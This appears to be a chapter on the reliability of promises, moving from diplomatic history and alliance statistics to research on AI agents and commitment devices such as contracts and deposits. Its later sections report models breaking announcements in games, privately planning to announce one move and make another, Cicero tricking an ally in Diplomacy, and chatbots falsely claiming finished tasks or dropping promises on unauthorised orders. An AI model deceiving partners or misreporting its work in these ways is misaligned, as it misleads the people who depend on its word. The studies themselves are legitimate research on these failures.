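Kramer is probably right that nobody promised Gorbachev anything about Poland or Hungary. A general assurance about Soviet security is not a promise about who may join an alliance, and Soviet negotiators had seven months to ask for such a promise. But a Soviet listener could reasonably have taken American talk of a shared European order to mean that NATO would not advance towards the Soviet border, and American officials had little reason to correct him.

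Even a clear promise would have been weak, because the Soviet Union had to carry out its side of the bargain first. Lipson notes in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* that an agreement is vulnerable when one side collects its benefits at once and the other has to wait. The last Russian troops left Germany in 1994, so Moscow had nothing left there to withhold when NATO invited its first new members in 1997.

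### A foreign minister without a cabinet

On 11 April 1987 King Hussein of Jordan met Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, at a private house in London. They agreed on a plan for an international peace conference under the United Nations. The conference would not be able to impose a settlement, and the Palestinians would attend in a joint delegation with Jordan. Peres served in a coalition government led by his rival Yitzhak Shamir, who feared that such a conference would press Israel to accept terms it did not want.

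The agreement between Hussein and Peres was weak from its opening lines, which describe an accord between the government of Jordan and the foreign minister of Israel, "pending the approval of the Government of Israel". Hussein was committing Jordan, but Peres was promising only to seek his government's approval.

Peres had a plan for getting round Shamir. As Hussein told it in The New York Review of Books, Peres would send the text to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and within 48 hours it would come back as an American proposal. Peres said Israel would accept it, and Hussein said Jordan would. Nothing happened for two weeks. Shultz then wrote to Shamir asking for his views on an agreement he described as the work of Peres and Hussein, which revealed that the proposal was not American.

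Peres had already told Shamir about the agreement but refused to give him a copy, and Shamir had sent Moshe Arens to Washington to stop it. In May Peres failed to get it through an inner cabinet in which half the ministers came from Shamir's party. "I agreed with him on something and he couldn't deliver," Hussein said. The following year Hussein gave up Jordan's claim to the West Bank.

Peres seems to have been sincere, so better knowledge of his character would not have helped Hussein. The receiver of a promise has to multiply the chance that the promiser is trustworthy by the chance that he can deliver. With the two-thirds threshold of the worked example, a receiver who is 90 per cent sure that the promiser is honest must also be at least 74 per cent sure that he can deliver. Hussein lost no territory or troops when the promise failed, because Jordan did not have to do anything until Israel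 approved. His next bargain with Israel, in January 1991, was with Shamir.

### The Gentlemen's Agreement

Peres never had the authority he needed, but Theodore Roosevelt had enough to make his bargain with Japan work for sixteen years, until Congress ended it.

In October 1906 San Francisco's school board ordered Japanese pupils into a separate school for Asian children. Japan, which had defeated Russia the year before, protested at the insult. Roosevelt persuaded the board to take the pupils back. Californians also wanted to keep Japanese workers out, but Japan would not tolerate an American law that singled out its citizens. In notes exchanged during 1907 and early 1908, Japan agreed to stop giving passports to labourers bound for the American mainland, and in return the United States would not exclude them by law.

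Japan largely kept its promise. Arrivals from Japan fell from 30,226 in fiscal year 1907 to 3,111 in 1909. But the agreement let residents bring in their families, and thousands of men married women in Japan by proxy after exchanging photographs. The Japanese population of the U.S. mainland grew from about 72,000 in 1910 to 111,000 in 1920, partly through births. Many Californians took this growth as proof that Japan was cheating. Japan stopped issuing passports to these "picture brides" in 1920, although the agreement allowed them to come.

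In 1924 Congress was debating an immigration bill that would shut out the Japanese completely. Opponents of the Gentlemen's Agreement complained that they did not know what was in it, because the two governments had never published the diplomatic notes that set out its terms. The secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, arranged for Japan's ambassador, Masanao Hanihara, to write a summary for the Senate. Hanihara reported that over fifteen years only 8,681 more Japanese had entered the mainland than had left it. He added that a quota set on the same basis as other countries' would admit 146 Japanese a year.

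He also warned that exclusion would have "grave consequences" for relations between the two countries. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge called this a "veiled threat", and the Senate voted 76 to 2 against recognising the agreement. President Calvin Coolidge said he regretted the exclusion clause but signed the law in May.

Neither government that made the bargain broke it. Because the agreement was informal, Roosevelt avoided a fight in the Senate in 1908, but no senator had voted for it or had a stake in defending it. A ratified treaty might have been harder to discard, though not impossible. In 1888 Congress violated a treaty with China by barring Chinese labourers from returning to the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld the law.

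### Agreement in words only

On 29 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow. The text was published, so it had none of the obvious weaknesses of a private spoken promise. In it, the two countries said they would base their relations on "peaceful coexistence", exercise restraint, and not seek "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other".

In Soviet doctrine, peaceful coexistence meant avoiding war between the great powers while continuing the struggle between capitalism and socialism everywhere else, including by helping revolutionary movements in Africa. Many Americans understood the same words as a promise to leave places like Africa alone. The political scientist Alexander George called these parts of the document a "pseudoagreement". Lipson, who cites him, adds that the document wrongly suggested that the United States accepted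 the Soviet position.

The difference became clear as soon as the two sides had to apply the words to a real case. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The Soviet Union had known some days beforehand but had not warned Washington, and many Americans regarded this as a breach. In 1975 Soviet aircraft and ships helped Cuba send troops into Angola's civil war. A few months later Brezhnev told his party's congress that détente, the relaxation of tension between the two powers, did not abolish the laws of class struggle. He could argue that he had never promised otherwise. Soviet officials also had complaints, since the United States was working hard to push them out of Middle Eastern diplomacy, which looked very much like seeking unilateral advantage.

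In 1990 the scope of a phrase was unclear, while in 1972 the text hid the two governments' opposite policies. Negotiators can sometimes uncover a pseudoagreement before they sign by asking each side whether the text allows a specific action, such as sending soldiers to one party in a foreign civil war. Nixon and Brezhnev each had a reason not to ask, because a summit with a declaration of principles looked better at home than one without, and the Soviet government valued being recognized as an equal.

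### How common informal agreements are

Four failures cannot show how often informal promises fail unless we also know how many promises were made. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, made the first serious attempt to count them for the United States. No office had kept a central list, so they searched public sources, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to more than twenty federal agencies, and sued three departments. They collected over 3,000 agreements.

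Formal agreements have become rarer. Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about 5. Executive agreements, which bind the United States under international law but don't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, fell from 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, told Congress that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

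Most of the 3,000 nonbinding agreements cover routine matters, such as sharing information between regulators. A single verb can determine whether a text is binding. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that the State Department might reply to a draft by asking him to change "shall" to "intend to". But the category also includes the 2020 agreement with the Taliban on American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Joe Biden later said that it had protected Americans as they left, and that the Taliban would probably have attacked if he had stayed past the final deadline. If he was right, fear of retaliation made a nonbinding agreement effective.

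The count has two large limits. It covers only agreements with a joint text, so it would leave out a promise like the one Hussein gave Shamir. It also records what governments agreed to do but not whether they did it.

Researchers have scored how well governments keep one kind of nonbinding promise, the commitments in communiqués from the annual summits of leading industrial democracies, now the G7. George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels examined about 200 economic commitments from the summits of 1975 to 1989 and found that governments had achieved roughly a third of what they promised. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which scores selected promises after each summit, usually reports compliance of around three quarters. The gap is probably due more to the scoring than to any change in governments' honesty. Von Furstenberg and Daniels looked mainly at results, such as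 whether inflation had fallen, while the Toronto group gives credit for action towards the goal.

### How often formal promises hold

Military alliances are among the most solemn promises that states make. In 1980 Alan Ned Sabrosky reported that states had fought beside their allies in only 27 per cent of cases when a war gave them occasion to. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell objected in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that many of these allies had never promised to fight in that kind of war. A treaty might cover only an attack by one named country, or promise only neutrality. When they read the treaties and counted only the wars that triggered the terms, they found that allies had kept their promises much more often.

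Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann repeated the analysis in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), using revised data that covered almost sixty more years.

| Study | Wars covered | Commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | about 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | about 50% |
| – before 1945 | | 66% |
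| – from 1945 | | 22% |

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's findings for the years before 1945 are fairly close to those of Leeds and her colleagues. They disagree mostly about the years afterwards, and the 22 per cent figure does not show that modern alliances are worthless. Alastair Smith pointed out in the 1990s that an aggressor prefers to attack states whose allies it expects not to fight. The alliances tested in war are therefore disproportionately the unreliable ones. The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member, so the alliance's greatest success is not counted in that figure.

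The figures still show that formality guarantees little when keeping a promise means going to war. Lipson argues that a government in that position decides mainly by what it stands to lose right away, and that its allies know this. He also cites the 1939 pact between Hitler and Stalin. It gave each of them half of Poland at once, but their promise not to attack each other lasted 22 months.

### Which terms go with a longer peace

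Page Fortna asked whether peace lasts longer when a ceasefire has more detailed provisions, which is a more useful question than whether the agreement is formal. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) and the book *Peace Time* (2004), she measured how long peace lasted after each of 48 ceasefires between states that had fought each other since the Second World War. Some of these ceasefires had detailed provisions and others had hardly any.

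Peace lasted longer where the agreement was stronger. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from an outside power, and joint commissions for settling disputes all helped. The monitoring group set up for Lebanon in 1996 was one such commission. These measures either make an attack harder or help each side find out whether an incident was deliberate.

Fortna found that the terms of an agreement still mattered after she accounted for other things that affect the chance of renewed war, including how decisive the victory was, how costly the war had been and whether the two states had a long history of conflict. She was trying to address the possibility that enemies accept strong terms only when they have already decided to stop fighting, in which case the peace would have lasted anyway. She also found reason to think that the bias often runs the other way, because belligerents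 take more trouble over an agreement when they expect it to be fragile. But with 48 cases and so many possible causes, the estimate for any single provision is rough.

### Why nobody has a fair comparison

The Toronto group's figure of three quarters for summit promises and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's figure of half for alliances do not show that informal promises are more reliable, because a promise to review a trade rule requires much less of a government than a promise to go to war. Raustiala, in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, points out that agreements differ in how much change they demand, whether anyone monitors them, and whether they are legally binding. A simple comparison of treaties with pledges mixes these three differences together.

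These invented figures show how misleading the result can be. Governments make 100 informal promises, most of them easy to keep, and 100 treaties, most of them hard to keep.

| | Easy promises kept | Hard promises kept | All promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 81 of 90 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 85% |
| Treaty | 38 of 40 (95%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 74% |

States keep treaties more often than informal promises, whether the promises are easy or hard, but informal promises look more reliable overall because so many of them are easy. Easy promises can also make treaties look too reliable. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because the treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway.

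Secrecy distorts the record further. When one side breaks a secret promise, the other has a reason to complain in public, but when both sides keep one, they may never mention it. Suppose governments make 100 secret promises and keep 80. If historians eventually hear of half the broken ones and a tenth of the kept ones, they will know of ten broken promises and eight kept ones, and will think that most secret promises are broken. For years after 1962, a historian counting informal promises would have left out the Kennedys' promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, which they kept.

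It is also hard to decide what counts as a failure. The Gentlemen's Agreement ended in a breach, but it worked for sixteen years, longer than many treaties last. The London Agreement never came into force, so strictly speaking nobody broke it. Anyone scoring the assurances of February 1990 would first have to choose between Kramer's account and Shifrinson's.

One case comes closer to a fair test, because the same terms existed as an unratified treaty and as an informal promise. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 if the Senate had approved it. Lipson records that Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, repeated in June 1985 that the United States would not undercut it, while accusing the Soviet Union of violating it with a new missile. The United States stayed within the overall limits on strategic weapons until late 1986, when it exceeded them by putting one more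 bomber with cruise missiles into service. By then it had observed those limits for nearly a year longer than the treaty would have required.

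## How AI agents keep and break promises

Researchers can put an AI agent in the same situation thousands of times and read the reasoning it writes before acting. This makes it easier to study whether agents keep their promises than whether state leaders do, since nobody can rerun a diplomatic crisis. Most current agents run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it.

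### Announcing one move and making another

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games, each played once by three to five players. In one game, fishermen share a lake. Each can catch up to five fish, but if the total exceeds three per fisherman, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. In another, diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. The other games involve volunteering for a thankless task, going to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half the players turn up, paying into a common pool, and working on a joint project whose reward depends on whoever works least.

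Every player announces a move and then chooses one in private. The announcements are cheap talk because they don't directly affect the payoffs. The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models write them. They listed every combination of announcements, calculated who could gain by departing from them, and told the model what it and the others had "announced". Each model faced about 750 such situations, five times each, and the researchers used its most frequent answer in each situation. If that answer differed from the announced move, they counted it as a broken promise.

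On average, the models broke 56.6 per cent of these promises. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate hardly changed with the number of players.

On average, the models kept their announcements only slightly more often than a model that ignored them would have. The list pairs every possible announcement equally often with every situation, so a model that ignored its announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two possible moves and five times out of six in the three games with six. Its overall rate would be two thirds, which is exactly what GPT-5-mini scored.

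The list also includes announcements that nobody would want a player to keep. If three fishermen announce catches of two, four and four, the total is one more than the lake can bear. The first fisherman can save the lake by catching one fish instead of two, but the study counts this as a broken promise. To separate such cases, Shi and colleagues sorted the breaches by who would gain if everyone else did as announced:

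| Effect of the breach | How often models took the opportunity |
|---|---|
| The agent gains and the group is no worse off | 72.9% |
| The agent gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The agent does not gain but the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

On average, the models were about half as likely to break a promise for gain when doing so hurt the group as when it did not, but they differed widely. In the common-pool game, where every profitable breach hurts the other players, GPT-5 broke 83 per cent of its promises and Qwen3-30B broke none.

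In the joint-project game, Qwen3-30B broke about 4 per cent of its promises, although breaking them would have benefited it in five out of six situations. It may have kept its promises partly because it did not work out the gain from breaking them. The best move in this game takes some arithmetic to find, and the weaker models often missed it.

Another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. About half did not mention the announcement, and only about one in six included open discussion of breaking a promise or strategic reasoning about it. The researchers conclude that models usually broke promises by pursuing the payoff without reflection, not by deliberately deceiving. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers asked for only brief reasoning, and a model that noticed its promise but gave it no weight had little reason to mention it.

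They also argue that if a model breaks an announcement somebody else wrote for it, it would probably break its own. Vanberg's experiment suggests this isn't true of people, who felt bound by their own promises but hardly at all by another person's.

### Plans written before the announcement

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models make their own announcements. Five agents played each of the same six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn and chose their moves. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and scored one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The researchers ran 126 combinations of game and players 20 times each, which produced about 126,000 decisions.

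When all five agents used the same model, they broke their announcements at these rates:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dinner bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Crowded bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Shared lake | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Common pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Joint project | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Every model's honesty varied from game to game. Claude kept every announcement in the joint project, where all five agents did best by working as hard as they could, but broke most of its announcements in the volunteering game.

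In the groups that broke their word most, the agents had nearly always planned to. Their private plans named one move to announce and another to make. Across all eighteen groups in the table, about four fifths of the breaches were planned in this way. In these cases the decision came before the message, which is the order Aumann had in mind. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, which had planned only 4.5 per cent of its breaches and seems to have switched moves after reading the other announcements.

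The instructions may have encouraged such plans by telling each agent to maximise its outcome and requiring it to state separately what it would do and what it would say. A written plan is also more text from the model, and may not reveal what determined its choice.

Agents sometimes helped the group by breaking their announcements. At the shared dinner, the five Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, close to the 3.00 they would have earned by cooperating fully. The five GPT agents all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00.

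Honesty did not always bring cooperation. In the dinner game, Claude's agents all broke their word in the first round, but only 6 per cent did in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish instead of cooperating but now announced it truthfully, and they still earned 2.00. In the common-pool game, Claude's agents became both more honest and more cooperative, and their earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07 out of a possible 7.50.

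The dinner game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 3 if all cooperate (R), 2 if all cheat (P) and 6.8 if it alone cheats (T). By the formula for repeated play, even permanent retaliation would deter cheating only if an agent valued the next round at 79 per cent or more of the present one. Students in Barcelona also promised to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and then mostly defected, so GPT's behaviour in this game is not unique to machines.

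### When models read the same words differently

When Claude and GPT played in the same group, both announced the cheap dish in the first round and usually ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust scores for each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although neither had cooperated, because the scores measured only whether an agent did what it announced.

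A lone Llama agent earned 0.82 a round among four GPT agents, while they earned 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, while they earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues attribute it to Llama behaving as if the others' announcements were commitments, and ordering the cheap dish when they said they would, whereas GPT and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk. If they are right, the agents had a pseudoagreement like the one Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972.

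Part of the gap may simply reflect a tendency by Llama to order the cheap dish, since it did so among its own copies even though the others had announced the expensive one. There was also an exception in the full results: when two Llama agents dined with three GPT agents, the Llamas earned 4.38 each and the GPT agents about 1.53. The safer conclusion is that the same announcement may not signal the same thing from two different models, and that testing each model on its own will not reveal the mismatch.

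### Promises an agent cannot keep

A chatbot that answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to do it, because it runs only when the user writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study promises like this, which fail without any intent to cheat. King Hussein could read in the London Agreement that Peres still needed his government's approval, but a user usually cannot see what tools a chatbot has.

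Researchers sent 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four small models that anyone can download and run. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9 per cent of replies either promised something the model could not do (37.2 per cent) or claimed it had already done it (8.7 per cent).

The failure rate depends heavily on what users ask. Requests to remember something for next time failed in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for requests taken from recorded voice-assistant commands. The researchers wrote more than half of the requests from templates because they found hardly any suitable ones in public chatbot logs. Their automatic checker was also too strict, but even if every reply on which it disagreed with human reviewers is counted as a success, at least 31.5 per cent failed.

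Giving the models a tool to schedule reminders reduced failures to 14.8 per cent, but they never used the tool for 7.6 per cent of the promises that required it. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies when it had no tools, mostly because it told users it could not do what they asked. That figure may be too low, because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own.

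Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the agent can and cannot do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Tell it to use the tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite the failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

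Rewriting works best, but it only corrects what the user believes. The user learns there will be no reminder, and the agent still does not set one.

### Who may cancel a promise

An agent that can keep a promise also needs to know when it no longer has to. Normally only the person who received the promise, or someone authorised by that person or the agent's operator, can release the agent from it. Rank does not matter, so Hussein's generals could not have released him from his promise to Shamir.

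Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this in a simulated office chat. An employee asks the agent to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the agent agrees. Later somebody tells it not to bother. The researchers scripted 1,440 episodes and report results from 1,080 of them for each of six models. Without a rule about who could cancel, the models made these errors:

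| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Dropped it on the word of someone without authority | Carried it out after the recipient cancelled | Obeyed a colleague who revived a cancelled promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 39% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 39% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-6-luna | 36% | 58% | 8% | 72% |
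| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% | 8% |

The first column is a baseline for the second. Llama, for instance, dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when the wrong person had tried to, so it was probably forgetting them rather than obeying that person.

The smallest Qwen model would acknowledge a cancellation and book the room anyway a few messages later. The larger Qwen model remembered cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. When a colleague told it outright to drop somebody else's promise, it did so 89 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol's lower figure in the table also covers hints and automated notices, which the model usually checked with the recipient before acting on them.

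These errors need different remedies. A paragraph explaining the rule on who may cancel a promise raised GPT-6.1 Sol's share of fully correct episodes from 50 to 81 per cent, but it did not stop the small models from acting on cancelled promises. Letting agents keep a written record of each promise and its status mostly stopped this. The smallest Qwen model then carried out 6 per cent of cancelled promises instead of 67. But without the rule, agents also recorded cancellations from people who had no authority to make them. GPT-6-luna handled 83 per cent of episodes correctly with both the record and the rule, and 49 per cent with the rule alone.

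### The Diplomacy players of 2022

Before these studies, researchers had examined broken agreements in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players need allies to advance, and they negotiate before each turn, but the rules don't require them to keep their agreements.

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that exchanged formal contracts instead of sentences. In one type of contract, each side agreed to stay out of the other's territory on the next turn, while another type specified each side's exact moves. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that could not.

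The researchers then allowed agents to break their contracts. Even simple cheaters won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word. But when most of the other agents retaliated against any agent that broke a contract, simple cheaters won less often than honest agents. A cheater that adapted to this threat did best by breaking contracts very rarely.

Retaliation did not fully solve the problem, because the adapted cheater kept a slight advantage. Punishing cheaters also hurt the punishers, so agents that kept learning would have some reason to stop punishing. A Diplomacy player can at least aim its retaliation at the cheater, but at the shared dinner an agent can punish a cheater only by ordering the expensive dish, which costs every other diner just as much. That may be one reason GPT and Claude did not learn to cooperate there in ten rounds.

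In the same year, the technology company Meta introduced Cicero, an agent that negotiated with human players in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that over 40 online games Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, and an article in The Conversation described it as "almost entirely honest".

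*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, disputes this. In one game Cicero, playing France, conspired with Germany to trick England. It convinced England that it was protecting the North Sea, then told Germany they were ready to attack. In other games it broke agreements.

The two accounts differ partly over what honesty requires. By the survey's standard, a player must mean a promise when making it and act on it later. An agent that states only its current plans can still change them a turn later, when its ally has already moved. The North Sea episode is worse than a change of plan if the survey is right that Cicero never intended to keep its promise.

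Later researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by recording intentions separately from messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a reassessment of Cicero, identifies broken commitments by comparing a player's initial intentions, messages and final orders. The private plans in the ten-round games serve the same purpose. *M3-BENCH* (2026) extends the comparison to 24 games, from the prisoner's dilemma to the party game Werewolf, and scores how well an agent's actions, reasoning and messages agree.

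### From games to deployed agents

The receiver of an AI agent's promise would need evidence from a situation with similar payoffs before comparing the promise's reliability with the trust threshold. Shi and colleagues warn against using the rates from their ten-round games, which run from 0 to 99 per cent depending on the game, as estimates for deployed systems. The one-shot games' average of 57 per cent broken promises likewise does not show that an AI agent's promise is 43 per cent reliable.

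The instructions also matter. A company's purchasing agent may have orders to get the best price, much as the models in the games were told to maximise a payoff. But its operator may also tell it to honour agreements, and it may have to deal with the same supplier next month. The models in the games were not told to honour agreements, and they faced no penalty for a breach beyond what the other players could do. Their announcements were also statements of intention. A model might take an explicit promise to a named partner more seriously, but the experiments do not test this.

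The games give good evidence that these models have no stable habit of treating their announcements as binding, since such a habit should have survived a change of game. They also show that an agent can write down a plan to mislead others when nobody has asked it to deceive. A careful operator should expect that both problems could occur outside the laboratory, though a dinner game can't show how often.

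The studies of reminders and office chats are closer to ordinary use, so their results probably apply more broadly, at least to small models with few tools. But the stakes in these studies are low, and the conversations are short or scripted.

Some of these failures seem less common in newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol rarely promised what it could not do. It carried out a promise that the recipient had cancelled only when a colleague revived it, and even then rarely. But it still accepted cancellations from the wrong people until somebody told it the rule. The comparison was also mostly with much smaller models, so the improvements may be due to size as much as to age.

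When an agent could gain by breaking a promise, greater ability also helps it notice the opportunity. In the one-shot games, GPT-5 overlooked almost none of the chances to gain by breaking a promise without leaving the group worse off, while the smaller Qwen3-30B overlooked many. Neither of the studies that included GPT-6.1 Sol let it gain by breaking its word, so its better record there does not indicate what it would order at the shared dinner.

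## Commitment devices for AI agents

In Shi and colleagues' dinner game, agents that broke their word risked only the loss of the others' cooperation. Companies could train their models to be more cooperative, but *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this relies on users and model providers choosing to do it. A company that declined could exploit the rest. The alternative is to leave the agents selfish and change the rules of their interactions so that even an agent that would exploit others does better by keeping its word.

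### Contracts and deposits

In a payment contract, the agents agree beforehand that certain moves will trigger a payment from one to the other. They submit a list of payments, and whoever runs the system collects them. Suppose two exploiters from the worked example sign a contract under which a defector pays t to the other party. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Each agent then faces these payoffs:

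| Own move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 + t |
| Defect | 6 − t | 2 |

If the other side cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when t ≥ T − R = 2. If the other side defects, the condition is t ≥ P − S = 2. The smallest transfer that makes cooperating at least as good as defecting in both cases is therefore 2, and any larger transfer makes it strictly better.

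The smallest effective collateral was also 2, but a transfer has the extra benefit of compensating the victim. A cooperator whose partner cheats now gets 0 + 2 = 2, the same as if it had defected. It no longer loses by trusting an exploiter, so its trust threshold falls from two thirds to zero.

Both sides have to agree to the contract. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players in a prisoner's dilemma will not cooperate if each can only commit to payments unilaterally. Somebody also has to establish what each agent did, which is easy in a game with two moves but much harder if an agent has promised to make its best effort. Some losses are hard to compensate, since a payment may be worth less to the victim than what it lost.

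A deposit is collateral in the form of money, which the agent's operator leaves with a third party. The third party will sometimes make mistakes. Let q be the chance that it punishes a real breach and e the chance that it punishes an agent that kept its word. An exploiter facing a cooperator keeps its promise when R − eF ≥ T − qF, so the deposit F has to satisfy

F ≥ (T − R)/(q − e)

With a perfect judge, the minimum deposit is again 2. If the judge catches 90 per cent of breaches (q = 0.9) and wrongly punishes 10 per cent of honest agents (e = 0.1), the deposit must be at least 2.5, and an honest agent loses 0.25 on average. If the judge does no better than chance, q equals e and no deposit is large enough.

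A medieval hostage was usually dear to the person who made the promise, but a software agent normally owns nothing, so its operator loses the deposit if the agent breaks a promise. A deposit therefore works mainly by giving the operator a reason to choose and supervise the agent carefully. This could help even with the small models that broke promises because they forgot them, since their operators would have to pay for the lapses.

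### Mediators and reputation records

The mediator in these games is a program that moves for any agent that delegates to it, following a rule that everyone can read in advance. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does.

Two exploiters that both delegate get 4 each. If one stays out in order to cheat, the mediator defects for the other, and the one that stayed out gets at most 2. Delegating carries no risk, because an agent that delegates alone gets what it would have got by defecting. Under a worse rule, where the mediator cooperates even for a lone delegator, the agent that stayed out would get 6.

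The agents give the mediator the right to move for them, so it doesn't need to punish anybody. An agent can hand over a purchase or a bid this way, though no government would hand its army to an outsider. The arrangement fails if the mediator departs from its published rule, or if an agent can delegate one move and cheat through another channel.

With a reputation record, agents disclose only their past conduct, and later partners enforce the promise by refusing to cooperate with known cheaters. The record needs enough detail to be fair. If it shows only that an agent defected, a reader cannot tell whether the agent was cheating or punishing a cheater. A fuller record also shows how the agent's earlier partners behaved, but it is harder to interpret.

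### The CoopEval experiments

Tewolde and colleagues compared these devices on the same six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma. Another was the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. The lower one wins a bonus at the other's expense, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both end at 2. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner decides whether to share the returns.

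The four types of mechanism were repeated play with the same partner, reputation records with changing partners, mediators, and payment contracts. The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0 per cent is their payoff if everyone defected and 100 per cent is their payoff if everyone cooperated. The figures for single games are calculated from the average payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | All four |
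|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Repeated play | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 69% |
| Contract | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most games. Contracts worked best overall, but repeated play did better in the trust game.

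In theory, all these mechanisms except the simpler reputation record can sustain full cooperation between selfish agents that reason well at every step. The simpler record can too, but only under a weaker standard of rationality. Universal defection also remains possible. The differences in the table therefore depend on how easily the models find the cooperative solution and expect the others to find it too. A good signed contract makes this easy because it makes cooperation the best move whatever the others do. Under repeated play, an agent instead has to guess how its partner will respond in later rounds.

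The weak results for repeated play in two of the games are not due to a lack of future rounds. Under the threat of permanent retaliation, cooperation can be sustained in the four games if agents value the next round at least 25 to 63 per cent as much as the present one, depending on the game. The models were told that there was an 80 per cent chance of another round, which is above all four thresholds. But GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveller's and public goods games, when there was no earlier defection to retaliate against.

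The results for reputation were stranger. The models did worse with the fuller record, although in theory it should have helped them. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to work better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models evidently weren't using the records as the theory assumes.

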